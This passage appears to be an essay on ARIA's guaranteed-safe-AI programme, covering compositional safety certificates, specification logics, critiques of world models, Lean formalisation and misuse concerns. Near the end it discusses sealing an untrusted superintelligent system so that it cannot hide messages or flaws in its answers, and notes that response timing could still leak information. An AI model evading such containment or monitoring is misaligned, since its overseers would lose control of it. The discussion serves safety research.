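(V + W)′ ≤ −W + a²/2.

The bound no longer includes the decay of x, because all of it was used to offset x's effect on y. So when y is 0 and x is not, the bound no longer shows that the total falls.

Capucci and Myers track this loss with a function κ, which they call slack. A wiring is certified if the outside assumption, plus κ of the parts' guarantees, is at least the sum of the parts' assumptions. Here the outside assumption covers a²/2, so κ(V + W) must be at least V for all x and y. (The paper's example of this kind of connection appears to print the first system's assumption where the second's belongs.) For the whole to be stable, some decay must be left over, which means v − κ(v) must be zero at v = 0 and then increase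 without limit. But when W is 0, κ(V) must be at least V, so no decay is left over and the plain sum fails the test.

Doubling the first function solves the problem. Its assumption becomes a² and its guarantee 2V, while the second system still needs only V, which is half of that guarantee. The slack κ(v) = v/2 is therefore enough, and it leaves v/2 over. Directly,

(2V + W)′ ≤ −V − W + a² ≤ −(2V + W)/2 + a²,

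so x² + y²/2 is a Lyapunov function for the pair.

The plain sum V + W would also have worked. With no input, (V + W)′ = −x² − y² + xy, which is at most −(V + W). The sum fails the slack test because the contract for x sets aside half of x's decay to absorb an input, and the wiring rule doesn't account for the part that is unused. As with the controller, a contract leaves out details that the proof may need, although here changing the weights is enough to compensate. Slacks also add up when engineers nest one wiring inside another, so two wirings that each use half the decay leave none.

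The second rule also holds for stability, but only under a stricter condition on the maps, that nothing except the equilibrium maps to the equilibrium. Otherwise a simplification could drop a variable that grows without limit, and a proof that the simplified model is stable would wrongly count as proof that the detailed model is stable.

Capucci and Myers had to construct this version by hand because their general recipe doesn't allow for slack. The result has the same overall form as the yes-or-no version, but the recipe may not work for other quantitative properties. In *A categorical approach to control Lyapunov and control barrier functions*, Moeller (2026) reports related results, joint with Aaron Ames, for a controller and the system it controls, treated as a single system. Finding a suitable function proves that a safe or stabilising controller exists, which helps an engineer who hasn't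 designed one yet.

### Specifications about whole histories

All these certificates concern states and how they change from one step to the next, but many specifications concern whole histories, such as "whenever the tank falls below 2, it is eventually refilled". An automaton with finitely many states can recognise a large class of these, called "ω-regular", by reading the run as it unfolds. Capucci and Myers name ω-regular specifications as the most important extension of their work, and also want to develop the example of partially observable Markov decision processes further.

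The proposal uses supermartingale certificates, the equivalent of Lyapunov functions for random systems. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never more than its present value. Suppose a buffer holds 3 jobs and gains or loses one with equal probability at each step, until it is empty or overflows at 10. The number of jobs divided by 10 never rises on average. It starts at 0.3 and equals 1 at an overflow, so the probability of an overflow is at most 0.3. ARIA's definition of correctness requires a guarantee of this form. Neustroev (2026) points out in *The Treachery of Certificates* that such functions are hard to find but easy to check, which is why researchers use neural networks to search for them.

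Neustroev also warns against confusing the function with the random process used in the proof. One function can give rise to many such processes, depending for example on when the run stops. In the buffer example, if new jobs keep arriving after the buffer empties, the function rises from 0 to 0.1 at that point and the proof no longer applies. The buffer will then eventually overflow with probability 1, even though the function and the starting value are the same.

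To check a whole history, one runs the system alongside the automaton and looks for a function on their joint states that can serve as a certificate. In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) prove that for random systems with countably many states, such a certificate exists whenever an ω-regular property holds with probability 1. For other probabilities, certificates can get as close to the true value as one likes. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the certificate or establish whether it splits into parts.

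Splitting the check into parts is harder for Myers's project, because the automaton may have to watch the entire plant. Capucci and Myers refer to an unpublished note in which Myers expresses these joint functions as maps on the original system, without the automaton attached. That could leave room for contracts between components. It also fits a talk from May, *Compositionality via 2-algebra* (Myers, 2026), in which he observes that many analyses amount to searching for a map between two systems of the same sort. If so, general theorems about how maps combine would apply to all of these analyses. However, Capucci and Myers say only that they believe the theory can be extended to whole histories.

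### Logics for writing specifications

A large model also needs a language for writing and combining specifications. Participants in ARIA's March 2024 programme discussion sketched one. It would represent a system as its possible trajectories, a specification as a relation between trajectories, and a proof that the system meets the specification as a map from one to the other. They suggested starting with a language broad enough to include existing verification techniques, such as assume-guarantee reasoning.

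José Siqueira, at the Topos Institute in Oxford, has since connected DOTS to regular logic, which has "and" and "there exists" but lacks "or", "not" and "for all". Siqueira (2025), in *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines*, organises the logic as a hyperdoctrine, which lists the statements one can make about each collection of variables and how those statements change when the variables do. Siqueira shows that a regular logic organised this way gives a theory of systems in the DOTS sense, where a "system" is a collection of variables together with a statement about them.

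Specifications can then be connected like components. Suppose one length of pipe loses at most 3 units of pressure, so p₁ − p₂ ≤ 3, and the next loses at most 2, so p₂ − p₃ ≤ 2. The joined specification requires that some pressure p₂ at the joint satisfies both inequalities. This simplifies to p₁ − p₃ ≤ 5, a specification for the whole pipe that no longer includes p₂. Siqueira's construction determines how to do this for nested wiring diagrams.

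Regular logic has no operators for time. In a short talk recorded in *Oxford Office short talks* (Siqueira, Le and Komalan, 2025), Siqueira sketched how to build formulas about behaviours from a logic about states. In *Free PLTL Algebras and A Coalgebraic LTL Extension of Hyperdoctrines*, Le (2025) described summer work with Siqueira on adding linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". Both would extend the same mathematics to specifications about histories, although being able to write a specification doesn't make it easier to check.

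In *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, an August seminar talk, Nachmany (2026) related these logics to systems with certificates, aiming to prove a system's properties by reasoning inside the logic. The slides list two kinds of work still to do. One is to extend the method to stronger logics, which Siqueira had already begun. The other is to write out certificates for specific Moore machines and show that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property.

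## Whether a proof about a model can make AI safe in the world

The plant can still flood even if the certificate is correct, because the certificate describes a Moore machine rather than the physical tank. Most published objections to guaranteed safe AI start from this gap, and they concern the wider agenda rather than Myers's work. Neither Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, nor Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, discusses his theory. The disputes that directly concern his mathematics are whether AI agents need a special language for models and whether people could use that language to cause harm. His mathematics also affects how large the drawbacks of a cautious model are.

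### When the model is wrong

Myers's two proof rules extend guarantees from parts to wholes and from simple models to detailed ones, but neither can be used to prove that a model matches the world. To apply the second rule to a real tank, an engineer would need a map of systems from the tank to its model, and nobody can check the update equation for a physical object in every state it might reach. Tank 1's certificate permits an inflow of 5 because, in the model, half the water drains at each step. If silt narrows the real outlet until only 40% drains, that inflow raises a full tank from 10 to 11, even though the proof about the model is still correct.

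Dickson gives the example of the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They had no such guarantee for the landing itself, or against a faulty transistor. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of a Mars mission failing to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer that researchers ask directly what could go wrong and why.

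*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) accepts that every model is imperfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 is accurate if the temperature stays below 50. Ammann therefore favours cautious overestimates, as the 2024 paper did. This also answers Dickson's complaint that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail, because a bound often needs much less data than a precise prediction. Dickson also assumes that advocates want to prove a failure rate of 0%, but Martinez Suñe pointed out that a specification may allow a small probability of harm.

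Allowing for uncertainty weakens the guarantees, however, and the effect can grow as parts are connected. Suppose the engineer allows for any drainage between 40% and 60%. To keep tank 1 at or below 10, the permitted inflow must fall from 5 to 4. Tank 1 may then release as much as 6 in one step, so tank 2's separate contract must permit an inflow of 6, and its level limit rises to 15. A third tank in the row needs a limit of 22.5 and a tenth needs about 384, whereas every tank had a limit of 10 when drainage was exact.

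Much of that caution is unnecessary. If both tanks start at or below 10, a joint check shows that together they never hold more than 20, and that tank 2 never exceeds 12. But the method was supposed to avoid joint checks. And if the outlet might block completely, a full tank can't safely accept any water, so the guarantee is true but useless. In a comment below Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that cautious models can be both sound and informative. That criticism is too strong for a single tank or power line, where engineers know the likely ranges, but it is a serious concern for a long chain of components.

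How well people know those ranges is disputed. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, argued in the comments on Dickson's post that physicists already have complete laws for everyday phenomena, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and design rules grounded in them. Another commenter answered that engineers seldom derive their models from those laws, and instead use different approximations for optical fibres and for friction, settle the details by measurement, and overbuild to suppress the effects they can't model. The commenter's account is closer to how engineers work. Myers's maps relate models exactly, so any link that is a measured approximation also needs an error bound.

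In July 2026, Dalrymple gave The Cognitive Revolution a different defense of world models. A model in his sense might support a proof that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%, but it isn't a simulator and can't forecast the weather 15 years ahead. He expects the proofs to be too complex for people to understand and the scientific assumptions beneath them to be short enough for people to audit. The audit might still take hundreds of thousands of scientists with AI assistance. This is plausible for the laws of physics, but the condition of a particular outlet pipe can change, so somebody has to keep inspecting it.

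As a further defence, Ammann proposes a run-time monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup when they diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still recover. The guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and the monitor checks for that, which answers Hatfield-Dodds's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

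A monitor is only useful if the warning comes in time. The car on the wet road detects that its brakes are weak when it starts to brake, 15 metres from the pedestrian, and it then needs 20 metres to stop. An outlet that silts up slowly gives much more warning. The claim that the backup can recover also depends on a model, although usually a simpler one.

### Harm that is hard to specify

An accurate model doesn't help if nobody can write down what the system must avoid. One commenter on Dickson's post showed that this difficulty arises even in pure software. A program can carry a proof that it never overruns its memory or drives two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to specify that its innocent-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet, because the specification would have to cover all the software the program might reach.

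Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that proving a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything harmful would require simulating a virus in a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading team simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes.

Defenders reply by proposing to prove less. Ammann suggests checking only whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter a human cell. She admits that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. It would miss some dangers too, since DNA can do harm without being a virus, for instance when someone inserts it into a cell by gene editing, as Dickson had noted. Omohundro makes a more modest proposal, in which a safety board draws up a list of approved sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. The proof then covers only the machine, while the board makes the biological judgement. Dalrymple's example in the July interview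 is an automated factory that provably makes only protective masks.

Such replies leave out most of what people want from AI. Ammann herself excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains to show that the agenda is feasible, but about the dangers of advanced AI in general to show that it is important. This criticism is fair to make of the agenda's broader claims, though not of a proposal to secure a power grid.

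Dalrymple would keep an untrusted superintelligent system in a sealed environment and accept an answer only if the system can prove that it is the unique best solution. Otherwise the system could hide a message or a flaw in its choice among equally good answers. For example, the specification for a mask would include cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps 50 tie-breakers such as the smoothest possible shape. He guesses that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks that people could specify this precisely.

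Even then, the time or energy the system takes to answer could carry information, as a reader of Ammann's post observed. The contracts of Capucci and Myers also can't guarantee uniqueness, because many designs may satisfy the same contract. Engineers can't find the best whole by choosing the best parts, since the cheapest pump may need the most expensive pipe.

Writing a specification requires some value judgments. ARIA's 2026 thesis includes research on how the people affected could deliberate over acceptable risks, and how to combine their preferences when they disagree. Such a process could give the risk limit r some legitimacy, but it is less likely to uncover a hazard that no participant has imagined. To find such hazards, Ammann proposes AI tools that look for surprising consequences of a draft specification. These tools should find some omissions but can't show that none remain.

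### What the proofs of 2026 change

The work needed to produce a proof was once among the strongest practical objections. When Ammann answered her critics in early 2025, she could point to AI provers whose success rate on a standard benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of AI agents wrote its 13 million lines in 11 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) followed in October, on the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof takes up about 15,000 pages. The formalization took Axiom's agents 24 days and 43.1 million lines.

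Smaller formalisation projects no longer need a large budget. In an experiment by Anthropic researchers, agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

The theoretical objection that verification takes too much computation has also weakened somewhat. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But when the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, there is always evidence that a computer can check quickly. Dalrymple's plan for certificates also relies on evidence being easier to check than to find. As Omohundro stresses, engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, so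 they needn't solve the hardest cases.

These achievements show much less about models of physical systems. Fermat's theorem takes one line to state, and a program confirmed that the agents had proved the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. There is no agreed statement of how a power grid behaves to compare a new model with, and the model's assumptions about demand, weather and failing equipment are claims about the world. Lean can't check whether such claims are true, so it will accept the assumption that half a tank drains at each step as readily as the assumption that a third does.

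Dickson had anticipated this in 2024, when he granted that AI would probably help with proving but said that modelling and specification were the greater difficulties. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who holds a grant to formalise Fermat's theorem, makes a similar distinction within mathematics. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the result shows nothing about mathematics but a great deal about what formalisation can now do.

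Formalisation can still improve a model. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found a problem in one published argument and proved the result another way. Engineers who formalised a model of a plant would probably find similar faults, such as missing cases and contradictory assumptions, but they wouldn't find a wrong drainage rate unless somebody measured the flow. AI may also help with the modelling, for instance by searching the scientific literature for hypotheses, as Ammann expects, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that AI can help with proofs.

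### Lean or a language of systems

The Lean proofs also raise an objection to Myers's own work. If agents can write 13 million lines of mathematics in Lean, they could presumably write world models in it too. A Moore machine takes only a few lines to define, and by 2024 Omohundro had already recommended that engineers model critical systems in tools like Lean.

The agents also divided their work into parts without any theory of systems. Their early attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because they lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026) describes as a tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used its map of the statements to decide what to prove next. The platform keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so one agent can build on a statement while another is still proving it, much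 as an engineer can rely on a neighbouring component's contract.

ARIA replies that existing proof tools were designed for people. It wants a system that stores models as structured objects rather than text, lets many agents edit their own copies at once, and rechecks only what has changed. The Fermat project supports this, since its agents needed more than Lean. But the solution there was a platform on top of Lean, and ARIA's argument is for a better database, which doesn't depend on double categories.

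The programme plans to let people use its proof assistant, Kolm, from within Lean, and to have Kolm accept proofs that Lean has checked, so people wouldn't have to choose between the two. Kolm is at an early stage, and Dalrymple calls it "a database more than it's a proof assistant".

A better defence of Myers is that people can use his theory's definitions and theorems inside a general proof assistant. Aberlé's framework in Agda already shows this for programs. Someone could prove the rules for combining contracts once, in Lean, for every machine of the right form. Otherwise, agents would have to prove that contracts combine for each new kind of model. That is a smaller burden than in 2024, because proofs have become much easier to produce.

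Human attention remains scarce. Nobody needs to read the 13 million lines about Fermat's theorem, because readers can understand the statement and leave the proof to the checker. But a model of a national grid might contain thousands of assumptions that people have to read. If every agent defines interfaces differently, auditors must work out what each connection means. With a shared definition, they would only have to learn one. Mathlib supplies shared definitions for mathematics, and Myers's framework could do the same for systems.

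This is a good argument for a common library, but it doesn't establish that the library must be Myers's. A useful test would be to have two groups of agents model the same plant, one group in plain Lean and the other with his framework. The experimenters would insert false assumptions into both models and count how many the human auditors caught.

### Who would adopt it

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best. Limiting AI to the role of a tool is also unstable, because anyone can ask the tool which action to take next and run it in a loop. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

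Ammann answers that developers can reuse a world model and a specification for many AI systems, which spreads the cost. Narrow applications have attracted some commercial interest. An ARIA team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and is building and testing tools with industrial partners. These customers already need reliability, so their interest doesn't show that a leading AI developer would accept limits on a general-purpose model.

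Buyers and regulators would also need to know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Dickson thinks this would take continuous physical inspection. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. ARIA still lists this as an open challenge.

Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that from 2022 to 2025 his work assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use his method or an equivalent one. He no longer thinks such a universal agreement is feasible, though he still considers the method technically feasible and backs the programme's engineering.

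One reason he gives is China's reported effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. If Chinese leaders believe they can catch up, they have less reason to accept a slowdown. The other reason is that alignment has gone well enough for each side to fear its rival more than its own AI. He thinks a major warning incident could still change this. He also thinks a narrower US–China agreement on misuse is feasible. Under it, developers would keep their most capable models behind safety filters instead of releasing them openly.

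Myers's change of mind doesn't affect the four premises about a modelling language, but he no longer assumes, as the original programme did, that everyone who mattered would adopt a safe way of using AI once one existed. He expects some AI systems to go rogue and many others to be aligned, and he now wants the aligned ones to use the tools to prove things to each other so that they can cooperate on defence. They would need a language with exact meanings to do this. However, the new plan depends on many AI systems being trustworthy to begin with, which the original plan was designed not to assume.

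### Baez's concern about misuse

Baez worries about how people might use the mathematics if it works. In August 2025, in a comment on his own post about a programme meeting in Bristol, he wrote that category theory is flexible enough for mathematics developed for epidemiology to be repurposed for AI. His own work on connecting open systems had already helped to inspire Myers's theory. Baez had decided not to join the programme, but he was undecided about whether to steer powerful mathematics towards good uses or avoid it altogether.

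Capucci, a participant in the programme, replied that the work was "next-gen control theory" that could help with tasks such as balancing electricity grids, and that he expected it to do more good than harm. He conceded that mathematicians working at this level of abstraction can't rule out harmful applications, but said they should encourage good ones and be politically active. Myers didn't take part in the discussion.

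Capucci's reply gives reasons for doing the work but largely accepts the concern. In a certificate, "Safe" is only a name for a set of states, so a weapons designer could use the same rules to certify that a drone stays on course for its target. A more immediate case is ARIA's plan to release its toolkit openly so that frontier AI companies can train their models' formal reasoning on it. Dalrymple called this a win-win in 2025, because models better at proofs would make the tools more valuable. Companies that train on the toolkit could also use the improved reasoning for purposes unrelated to safety.
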